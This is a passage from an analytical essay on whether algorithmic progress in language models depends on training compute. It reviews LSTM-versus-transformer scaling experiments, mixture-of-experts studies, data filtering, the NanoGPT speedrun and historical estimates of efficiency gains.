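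The speech results support Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute, using different data, a different loss and deeper LSTMs. They give less support to the size of the effect. With the speech exponents, a tenfold rise in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's gain by 1.4, compared with 1.9 for the text exponents. Over five orders of magnitude of compute, the gain grows by a factor of about 6 instead of 25.

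Other researchers have found that architecture hardly affects scaling exponents. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as the training set grows in several domains. Within each domain, better architectures and optimizers lowered the whole curve without changing its steepness.

*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested this for machine translation, with up to 512 million sentence pairs. It compared a standard transformer, a decoder-only transformer like the GPT models, and a hybrid that reads the source sentence with a transformer and writes the translation with an LSTM. Each had about 300 million parameters, and the same data-scaling exponent fitted all three. A developer could therefore make up for a worse architecture by using a constant multiple of the data, whatever the target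 loss.

These results conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' less than they seem to, because the exponents describe different things. Bansal and colleagues held model size fixed and added data, while Gundlach and colleagues let both grow with compute. Two architectures can benefit equally from extra data and still scale differently with compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, the exponent for compute is $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the exponents for parameters and data. With $p = 0.34$ and $q = 0.28$, it is 0.154. An architecture with the same $q$ but a $p$ of 0.20 would have a compute exponent of only 0.117.

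The hybrid also kept a transformer for reading the source, so it is a weak test of models that have no attention to earlier words. Bansal and colleagues say they do not know whether their finding extends to very different architectures.

Recent theory mostly supports fixed exponents. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two properties of text to predict how loss falls as data increases: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra token of context helps predict the next one. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched experiments with two styles of transformer. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, so architectural changes affect only the coefficients.

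Neither theory rules out a lower exponent for LSTMs. Cagnetta and colleagues tested transformers, and one of Liu and Gore's mechanisms is averaging across transformer layers. Liu and Gore also suggest that researchers might find model classes with better exponents. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, theory only partly explains why exponents seem to depend more on data than on architecture.

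Changes within a family of designs usually don't seem to change the scaling exponent, as with the retro and modern transformers. Switching to a different family may change it, but the evidence for this comes from two comparisons, both involving older LSTMs.

A newer LSTM may not have the same disadvantage. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, training each at its best size for a given amount of compute. The two fall close to a single line relating performance to size. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out LSTM variants developed after 2018, which makes sense for explaining history, since developers in 2017 could not have used them. But the gain they report is therefore the advantage over an old LSTM, not over every model that reads text one token at a time.

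### How much the extrapolation can bear

Epoch AI's essay accepts that scale dependence probably matters but calls the extrapolation heroic. In the paper's first version, the transformer experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ FLOP and the LSTM experiments below $10^{17}$, while the conclusions extended to $10^{23}$. The essay adds that a gap between the architectures that widens among tiny models could stop widening among large ones. Based on a conversation with Gundlach, it attributes the small experiments to a shortage of compute.

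The LSTM line is fitted to a particularly narrow range of compute. The first version describes a fit to points from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards, which for LSTMs span less than one order of magnitude. Even the gain at the lower loss threshold appears to depend on extrapolating that line. The transformer reached the threshold at about $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, so an LSTM that was 26 times less efficient would have needed nearly $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, well beyond the largest LSTM run.

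Small errors in the LSTM exponent greatly change the estimated gain. With the fitted exponent of 0.067, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows 25-fold as the LSTM's budget rises from $10^{17}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. With an exponent of 0.075 it would grow 9-fold, and with 0.060 about 60-fold. For comparison, Porian and colleagues measured transformer exponents ranging from 0.092 to 0.106. That spread is more than half the gap between the exponents of the LSTM and the modern transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

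In their sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from all innovations is between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, with a wider range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The bottom of the wider range is about what the 7.9-fold gain at small scale and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts would produce together if neither grew with scale.

The LSTM's single layer is also one reason to wonder whether a better LSTM would have scaled better. At a width of 192, one of the sizes in the experiment, the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, has about 9.6 million parameters in both models. The transformer has another 7 million in its layers, but the LSTM has only 0.3 million in its one layer, so widening it mostly enlarges the table. Embedding tables and output layers had already distorted Kaplan's exponents at small sizes, and they could distort this experiment's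 exponents too.

Gundlach and colleagues tested a two-layer LSTM, which was worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. Their choice of depth also follows Droppo and Elibol's rule of one layer for every 256 units of width. But by the same rule, an LSTM large enough to use $10^{22}$ FLOP would have many layers, and the fit included no such model.

The LSTM's short training window may also have handicapped it. The error signal that adjusts its parameters reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens in a passage. If larger models improve partly by using more distant context, as Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies, the short window may have flattened the LSTM's scaling curve.

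Gundlach and colleagues defend their results by noting that their transformer exponent agrees with Porian and colleagues', that they tuned all three kinds of model equally, and that their experiments are not much smaller than the ones in which researchers first explored many of these innovations. But they concede that a "golden" set of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, could shrink the gap or change how it scales. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning to scale transformers, and equal tuning in one project does not make up for that difference.

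There is a precedent in SGD, which researchers long thought was much worse than Adam for training transformers. *Is Your Batch Size the Problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) then found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

### Loss, ability and speed

All these gains are measured by loss on ordinary text. The models are too small for a useful comparison of their abilities, and two models with the same loss may differ in how well they follow instructions or use a long document. The experiment also excludes post-training, which has produced many recent improvements.

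Counting only FLOP also leaves out a practical advantage of transformers. They process tokens in parallel, which suits modern chips much better than an LSTM's token-by-token processing, so two runs with the same number of FLOP could take very different amounts of time. For a company deciding what to train, the transformer's advantage was probably larger than its compute-equivalent gain.

### How others have read the result

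No independent team appears to have repeated the LSTM comparison at larger scale, so responses in 2026 mostly reinterpret the same experiments. Forethought accepts the main finding but argues that it may understate scale dependence, because later work suggests that gains from mixture-of-experts models also grow with compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further, saying that Gundlach and colleagues show conclusively that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. This claim is too strong, because the widest range for their result includes almost no growth. The paper also offers a different explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, they might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already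 do to some extent.

If that explanation is right, the transformer's growing advantage would still be real, and a company would still lose the payoff effect if it stopped increasing its training budget. But researchers working with fixed compute might also find kinds of innovation that keep their value when compute doesn't grow.

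## Experiments on other innovations, from mixture-of-experts to small-scale speed records

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule are two of many changes developers have made to language models. If the others give the same gain at every scale, the payoff effect is mostly in the past. Experiments on other techniques have had mixed results. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models seems to grow with scale, while strict data filters become less useful. People also keep finding ways to speed up training on a machine of fixed size.

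### Sorting innovations by their dependence on compute

In a paper first released as *LLM-e Guess* (2025), Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort innovations in general. They call scale-independent innovations "compute-independent" and those whose gain grows with scale "compute-dependent".

They tested five techniques on small versions of GPT-2. Two of them, layer normalisation and rotary encoding of word order, also appeared in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation to suit a chip's memory, without changing the result. Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens. A transformer normally has several attention "heads", each storing its own record of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention saves memory by making them share one.

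Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the plain model took to reach a given loss divided by the number the modified model took.

| Technique | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
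| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The team counts the first three as compute-independent and the last two as compute-dependent. But the combined gain of the "independent" techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Taken at face value, this means their benefit depends strongly on scale and shrinks as models grow. The drop may instead be due to the short runs, since the full-size model needs about 600,000 steps to converge and the larger model was probably further from convergence.

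The larger-model figures for multi-query and sparse attention conflict with the reported losses. Both techniques ended with a lower loss than the plain model (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), which is a gain of at least 1 by the team's definition. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from a clear handicap at the smaller size to a clear advantage at the larger one, which would fit the theory better than the published figure does. Either way, the two model sizes are too close together to establish a trend.

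Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the 3.5-fold combined gain for a single model of 165 million parameters, although the current version of the paper reports it for the smaller of two sizes. Josephson, a co-author, acknowledges that the sorting relies on published work as well as the experiments. The team did not train a mixture-of-experts model, and it took the transformer's gain of 20 to 50 from published results on machine translation. A large gain at one scale doesn't show that the gain was smaller at another. The team also looked at which models used each technique and treated a technique found only in the largest ones as probably compute-dependent, but developers can have other reasons for that choice. Multi-query attention has a training gain of about 1 in the original work, meaning that it saves almost no training compute, and large models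 use it because it makes generating text much faster, by a factor of 12 in one early test.

Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the compute-dependent innovations are alike in that they all change the attention mechanism. Mixture-of-experts is a counterexample, since it normally does not change attention.

### How mixture-of-experts saves compute

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, sub-networks called experts replace each feed-forward layer, and a router picks the few that score highest for each token. The experts' extra parameters lower the loss.

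Ling-mini-beta, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion of them for each token. Training it therefore takes about as much arithmetic as training an ordinary dense model with 0.85 billion parameters. However, the chips still have to store all 17.5 billion parameters and move tokens between experts, which FLOP counts don't include.

Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, a figure they took from the literature rather than from their own experiments. Two studies that measured the gain at several scales found a larger gain that grows with scale.

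Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran over 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters that used only a small fraction of those parameters on each token. They varied the size of the experts, which earlier developers had usually made as large as the feed-forward layer they replaced. Smaller experts worked better because the router could choose a more precise combination for each token. With the best settings, a mixture-of-experts model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP matched a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. The projected gain exceeds 40 times above $10^{25}$ FLOP, but this extends the fit by more than five orders of magnitude.

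In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at Ant Group and found that the gain rose as the share of active experts fell and, for any given design, as compute increased. They predicted a gain of over 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP for a model that activates about 3 percent of its experts. To check, they trained such a model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times the compute, and their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. Their average benchmark scores were also close, at 45.5 for Ling-mini-beta and 44.0 for the dense model, though the dense model did much better on one set of hard reasoning tasks (48.0 against 35.7). This confirms the size of the gain near one compute budget, but the evidence that the gain grows with compute comes from the smaller runs,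 which used up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

### Why the two estimates differ

The gap between the headline figures of 20 and 7 understates the disagreement, because the two figures apply to different compute budgets. At $10^{20}$ FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of only about 4.6 for the design that reaches 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP.

Tian and colleagues offer three explanations. First, they defined expert size differently and tested smaller experts, and found that splitting experts too finely makes the model worse. Second, they chose the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, whereas Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout. Third, Krajewski and colleagues' models activated a smaller share of their experts, one in 64 instead of one in 32.

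The difference in active share explains little, because Tian and colleagues' formula implies that halving the share would raise the gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP only from 4.6 to about 5.5. The definition of expert size mostly changes how the two teams label their designs. Tuning is therefore the most likely cause. Tian and colleagues found that dense and mixture-of-experts models need different settings, so shared settings could have held back the dense models and inflated the gain. Neither team tested this directly.

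Both studies also contradict a 2022 paper by Aidan Clark and colleagues, which concluded that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models grow, and that dense models eventually overtake them. Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models need more data than dense ones to do well, so a fixed dataset handicaps them more as they grow. The gain from the same innovation can therefore grow or shrink with model size, depending on whether the experimenter also increases the data.

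The two recent studies agree that the gain grows slowly with compute. Each tenfold increase in compute raises it by about 15 percent in Krajewski and colleagues' figures and by about 26 percent in Tian and colleagues' formula. With compute growing fourfold a year, the gain rises 9 to 15 percent a year, which is small compared with the usual threefold yearly rate for all algorithmic progress. Most of the benefit comes when a developer first adopts the method. Some of the later growth also requires redesign, because the best expert size gets smaller as the compute budget rises.

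Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the progress they reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent changes. Counting mixture-of-experts as scale-dependent would raise that share to about 97 percent, if their constant gain of 2 were replaced with the gain of just over 7 that Tian and colleagues' formula gives at 2023 budgets. But this assumes that developers in 2023 built mixture-of-experts models as well as Ant Group did in 2025, which is doubtful.

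### A gain that shrinks: filtering the training data

Developers usually filter web text before training on it, removing pages that look repetitive, garbled or uninformative. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful but text is scarce.

They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half of the text and the strictest about 2 percent. They then trained models of increasing size on each version for increasingly long runs, repeating the text as needed. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute, but at high compute it gave the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters.

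Filtering hurts large models because it removes text they could have learned from. Small models lack the capacity to learn from poor pages without getting worse at good ones, but larger models have it. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words the experimenters had shuffled, presumably because related words still appeared together. Filtered text also runs out sooner, and repeating it helps less each time.

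For the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on unfiltered data would beat using a standard filter at around $10^{30}$ FLOP. They put the largest current training runs at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, some 2,000 times less. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since their biggest sample was 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to remain useful wherever compute is what limits training. As a company increased its compute budget, the gain from a fixed filter would shrink, but the company could also loosen the filter.

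Although this result goes against the payoff effect, it gives some support to the discovery effect. A researcher who could do only small runs would choose the strictest filters and be wrong about what works best at the largest scales. This argument applies whether an innovation's benefit grows or shrinks with scale, since small trials mislead researchers in both cases.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The main track started from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Because the hardware and the target never change, none of the progress can come from bigger training runs.

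Training took 45 minutes in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In June 2026, a post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds, down from 79.7, and credited it to AI-driven research by a group called Recursive. The total speedup is then about 35-fold.

In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a faster software library or adjusting a setting, accounted for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup. Techniques imported directly from papers or libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0, and inventions gave 1.6. These factors multiply, so imports account for more than half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Inventions became more common over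 time, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent and a human. METR rated none of the four as deep or as a breakthrough, though one agent found that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human had noticed. Four cases are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, especially since recent human records were of much the same kind. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts preceded each success, and METR warned again in July that people are more likely to report AI contributions that succeed.

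Agents have since done more on a separate track, which counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps in May, and the better one reached 2,930. By the time of a later Prime Intellect test, the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps, and the best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726.

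### What progress at a fixed scale can refute

The speedrun refutes the strongest version of the payoff claim, that algorithmic progress stops when training runs stop growing. It also shows that small experiments can produce innovations that matter at large scale. Muon, an optimizer introduced with the third record, has since been used to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

The speedrun is much weaker evidence of how fast progress would be without growing compute. The 31-fold figure measures time on a particular machine, so it includes better use of the chips as well as savings in arithmetic. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach used the speedrun to measure progress at a fixed scale, as a complement to the LSTM experiments. According to METR, Gundlach and, separately, Parker Whitfill estimated that FLOP efficiency had improved about 1.6- to 1.7-fold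 a year since the original GPT-2 of 2019. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little under half of the usual threefold rate. The gap is about what one would expect if much of measured progress depended on scale, but the speedrun covers one small model and a different period, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

The contest also cannot show whether any innovation's gain grows with model size, because it tests each one at a single scale. In a model a thousand times larger, some of these innovations may be useless and others, perhaps including Muon, may give larger gains.

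Even when the training run is fixed, the compute spent on experiments can vary. Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 runs and used roughly 14,000 chip-hours to take 60 steps off the record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each one percent of speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Contributors also imported techniques from outside the contest, in some cases from researchers with far more compute. If the whole field's compute had stayed at its 2024 level, they might have had less to import.

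### Reinforcement learning

All these experiments concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Many recent advances have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers, usually reasoning step by step, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Small models may benefit less because a model that almost never solves a problem gives the training almost nothing to strengthen. Forethought points to several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger ones, but knows of none that measures how the compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute. Such a study would be hard to design because earlier stages of training also affect the result, and because reinforcement learning may mainly help models with unfamiliar tasks, for which researchers have no agreed measure. Gundlach and colleagues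 cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but a single multiplier can't show whether the gain grows with training compute. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably does depend on scale, but says the evidence is not conclusive.

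## What the historical record of language models can and cannot separate

Most of the controlled experiments used small models, while the published results for historical models cover compute budgets many thousands of times larger. Forecasters take the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress from those published results. But developers adopted new methods and increased their compute budgets during the same years, so a gain from scale can be mistaken for progress over time.

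### How Ho and colleagues reached the threefold rate

Ho and colleagues gathered results for over 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia plus the Penn Treebank. About 230 of the models had all the data the analysis needed, which were loss, publication date, number of parameters and number of training tokens. Their training compute spans eight orders of magnitude.

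They then added the date to DeepMind's loss formula, by letting each parameter and each token count for more every year:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{n(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{d(Y - Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the publication date, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $n$ and $d$ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. Compute is proportional to $ND$, so effective compute grows at the rate $n + d$ even if actual compute stays the same. Efficiency in this formula depends only on the date, so a university's model and a Google model published on the same day get the same multiplier, whatever their size.

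The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in compute efficiency a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and no comparison in their dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Over the same nine years, the two ends of their interval give gains of 190-fold and 17-million-fold.

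### How time gets the credit for scale

Suppose every developer trains the same transformer year after year without improving it. Its scaling exponent is 0.093, as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. Reducible loss then falls by about 12 percent a year, entirely because of compute.

An analyst who sees one model a year has to divide the yearly fall in loss between compute and the date. With the LSTM's exponent of 0.067, the extra compute explains a fall of only 9 percent, and the analyst attributes the rest to a 1.7-fold yearly gain in efficiency. An exponent of 0.093 also fits every model perfectly, but it implies no gain in efficiency.

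The algebra shows why. Let $L$ be the reducible loss, $\alpha$ the scaling exponent and $\rho$ the effect of the date, and let compute grow at a steady rate $g$:

$$\log L = k - \alpha \log C - \rho Y, \qquad \log C = c + gY$$

$$\Rightarrow \quad \log L = (k - \alpha c) - (\alpha g + \rho)\,Y$$

The models reveal only the sum $\alpha g + \rho$. Any value of $\alpha$ will do if $\rho$ changes to compensate.

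To separate the effect of date from the effect of scale, an analyst needs models trained with unusually large or small amounts of compute for their year. A tiny model from 2023 would get the full benefit of nine years' progress if efficiency depended on the date, and much less if it depended on scale. Ho and colleagues' dataset contains models of many sizes in most years, so their problem is milder than the one in the example, but models with unusual amounts of compute are still scarce. In a discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a similar study of image classifiers, a member of the team explains that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down. Developers therefore have little reason to train small models with the latest techniques.

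Ho and colleagues tested versions of their formula in which the scaling exponents change. These versions explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation in models left out of the fit, compared with about 91 percent for the preferred version. A steady yearly multiplier and a steepening scaling curve therefore describe the same history almost equally well.

Their estimate for the transformer depends heavily on the formula. They assumed that the transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every size, and got a compute-equivalent gain of 6.6 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 7.2 at $10^{25}$. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to them, which is close to a 61-fold figure that the earlier paper quotes from an older comparison on machine translation.) Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives a gain of 352 at about $10^{22}$ FLOP. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, a fit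 that holds it nearly constant would assign the growth to other terms, including the date.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the chosen performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that the estimated pace for image classifiers varied about tenfold between easy and difficult targets. With a difficult target, algorithms seemed to explain nearly all the progress, because early models might have needed arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach it.

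### Developers choose their own budgets

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that leaving developers' skill out of the formula can also bias the result in either direction. Developers differ in skill within any year, and they decide how much compute to use after small trials show them how good their methods are. The fit underestimates progress over time if the most skilled developers also use the most data, because it attributes some of their skill to data, and it overestimates progress if skilled developers can succeed with less data.

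Whitfill ran simulations with the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study and a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress may be biased upwards. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while their fit gives about 0.04. The rate is the effect of time divided by this exponent, so Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that theirs is about nine times too high.

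That correction applies to the growth rate, so its effect on the total compounds. Dividing the whole rate by nine would reduce a threefold yearly gain to 13 percent and the 22,000-fold total to threefold. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain between an LSTM and a modern transformer at tiny scale, which is already more than threefold, so the full correction is hard to believe.

Part of the difference between the exponents probably comes from the irreducible loss rather than from selection. Ho and colleagues left this term out of most versions of their formula because they couldn't estimate it well from their data. A given improvement is a smaller percentage of total loss than of reducible loss, so leaving the term out makes both the exponent and the effect of time look smaller. Most of that distortion disappears when one is divided by the other, and Ho and colleagues found that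 including the irreducible loss barely changed their halving time. Whitfill's calculation, however, corrects only the exponent. Whitfill also says that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons besides selection. The direction of the bias is therefore still unknown, and Whitfill recommends running experiments or studying events that changed developers' compute without changing their algorithms.

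### Newer estimates are higher and even less certain

Three estimates from 2025 use abilities instead of loss. They cover more recent models and include some of the gains from post-training.

Whitfill and colleagues studied the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to estimate how much of this growth came from training compute, and counted the rest as algorithmic progress.

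Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. They estimated the effect of compute from three generations of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The first two generations imply that efficiency rises fivefold and fourfold a year, respectively, but Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold rise, and they could not explain the difference.

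Aaron Scher measured "catch-up progress" in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He tracked how the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each of a series of benchmark scores fell over time. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

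| Estimate | Models and measure | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023, loss on text | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025, length of tasks | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50, across three Llama generations |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, catch-up on benchmarks | 20-fold, Scher's overall guess | 2 to 200 (80%) |

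Scher's estimates of catch-up progress for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that this spread showed that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved confidence, but noted that even the lower results were mostly above threefold. The reader also thought threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

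Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because a later developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. A company building the most capable model has no better model to distill. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance for 3 percent of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute.

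None of these intervals allows for scale dependence. Ho, Denain and colleagues say that the yearly gain might be larger at $10^{25}$ FLOP than at $10^{21}$, but they lacked the data to check and assumed that it was the same. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies and wrote Epoch AI's essay on software progress, now guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. In the essay, Ho takes some comfort from several methods all giving rates of several-fold a year. But all of them treat efficiency as a multiplier that doesn't depend on compute, so their agreement is less reassuring if that assumption is wrong.

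### Rebuilding 22,000-fold from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues instead estimated the total gain by multiplying the gains from individual innovations. At their 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla's rule 3.7-fold, and everything they treat as scale-independent about 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88 percent of the total, and the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72 percent.

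That leaves a 6.5-fold gap below Ho and colleagues' figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the scaling exponents could explain it. Published estimates are about 1.7-fold for tokenizers and up to 3-fold for data, which together would nearly close the gap, but Gundlach and colleagues considered these estimates too uncertain to include.

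The gap also depends on which years are counted. The 22,000-fold figure extends Ho and colleagues' trend from 2014, but Gundlach and colleagues describe both totals as covering 2012 to 2023. At the yearly rate of 2.83-fold that Gundlach and colleagues quote for Ho and colleagues, eleven years would give about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be 28-fold.

Even an exact match between the two totals would be weak evidence, because each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. According to Epoch AI's essay, the totals also measure somewhat different things. The reconstruction makes it plausible that a few scale-dependent innovations produced most of the historical trend, but another mixture of causes could have produced the same trend.

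### Progress at fixed compute

If the reconstruction is right, a developer whose budget never grew would have seen far less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at $10^{16}$ FLOP could be as low as 20-fold, which is 31 percent a year over eleven years. For comparison, they put the hardware gain from Moore's law at 32-fold over ten years.

Forethought did a similar calculation for a fixed budget of $10^{18}$ FLOP, using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 155-fold at that budget, compared with 21,400-fold for developers whose budgets grew with the frontier. At the fixed budget, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

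Even the slower rate misrepresents a typical year, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from adopting the transformer. A group that already used transformers in 2017 and kept a small budget would have improved only 2.6-fold from scale-independent innovations by 2023, or about 17 percent a year, plus any gains from better data and tokenizers. The historical record therefore doesn't justify expecting threefold yearly progress to continue if compute stops growing.

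Forethought warns against simply replacing the threefold figure with a lower one. If different innovations become worthwhile at different budgets, the ones available at $10^{18}$ FLOP are weak evidence of how many remain to be found at $10^{27}$. Progress at a fixed but very large budget could be slower or faster than it was at a small one.

### Better data as a rival explanation

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as in the faster estimates, DeepSeek-V3's training recipe would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Epoch AI presents this as a puzzle in its essay, because the two models are fairly similar in design. Possible explanations include scale dependence and better training data.

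Beren Millidge argues for the importance of data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, and now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of over a billion dollars. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text, as an example of how much a small model can gain from such data.

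Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested the argument directly in a September 2026 article for the Dwarkesh Podcast. They took one public training recipe and text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text, so they scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

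At the largest budget, six years of better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold and six years of better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Data therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The newest recipe and newest data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, which is only a third of the 44-fold gain expected if the separate gains multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined small improvements to the transformer. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, but they mean that the improvements in benchmark score roughly add up, which can happen even if the compute savings don't multiply.

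These results conflict less with Gundlach and colleagues' than the headline suggests. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the innovation responsible for most of Gundlach and colleagues' total. It also uses a small fixed budget, so Patel and Han expect it to miss many gains that appear only in larger runs. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, and Mohri and colleagues' filtering experiments also suggest this. Patel and Han's experiment is still the most direct evidence available for small budgets after 2019, and it favours data as the larger source of gains.

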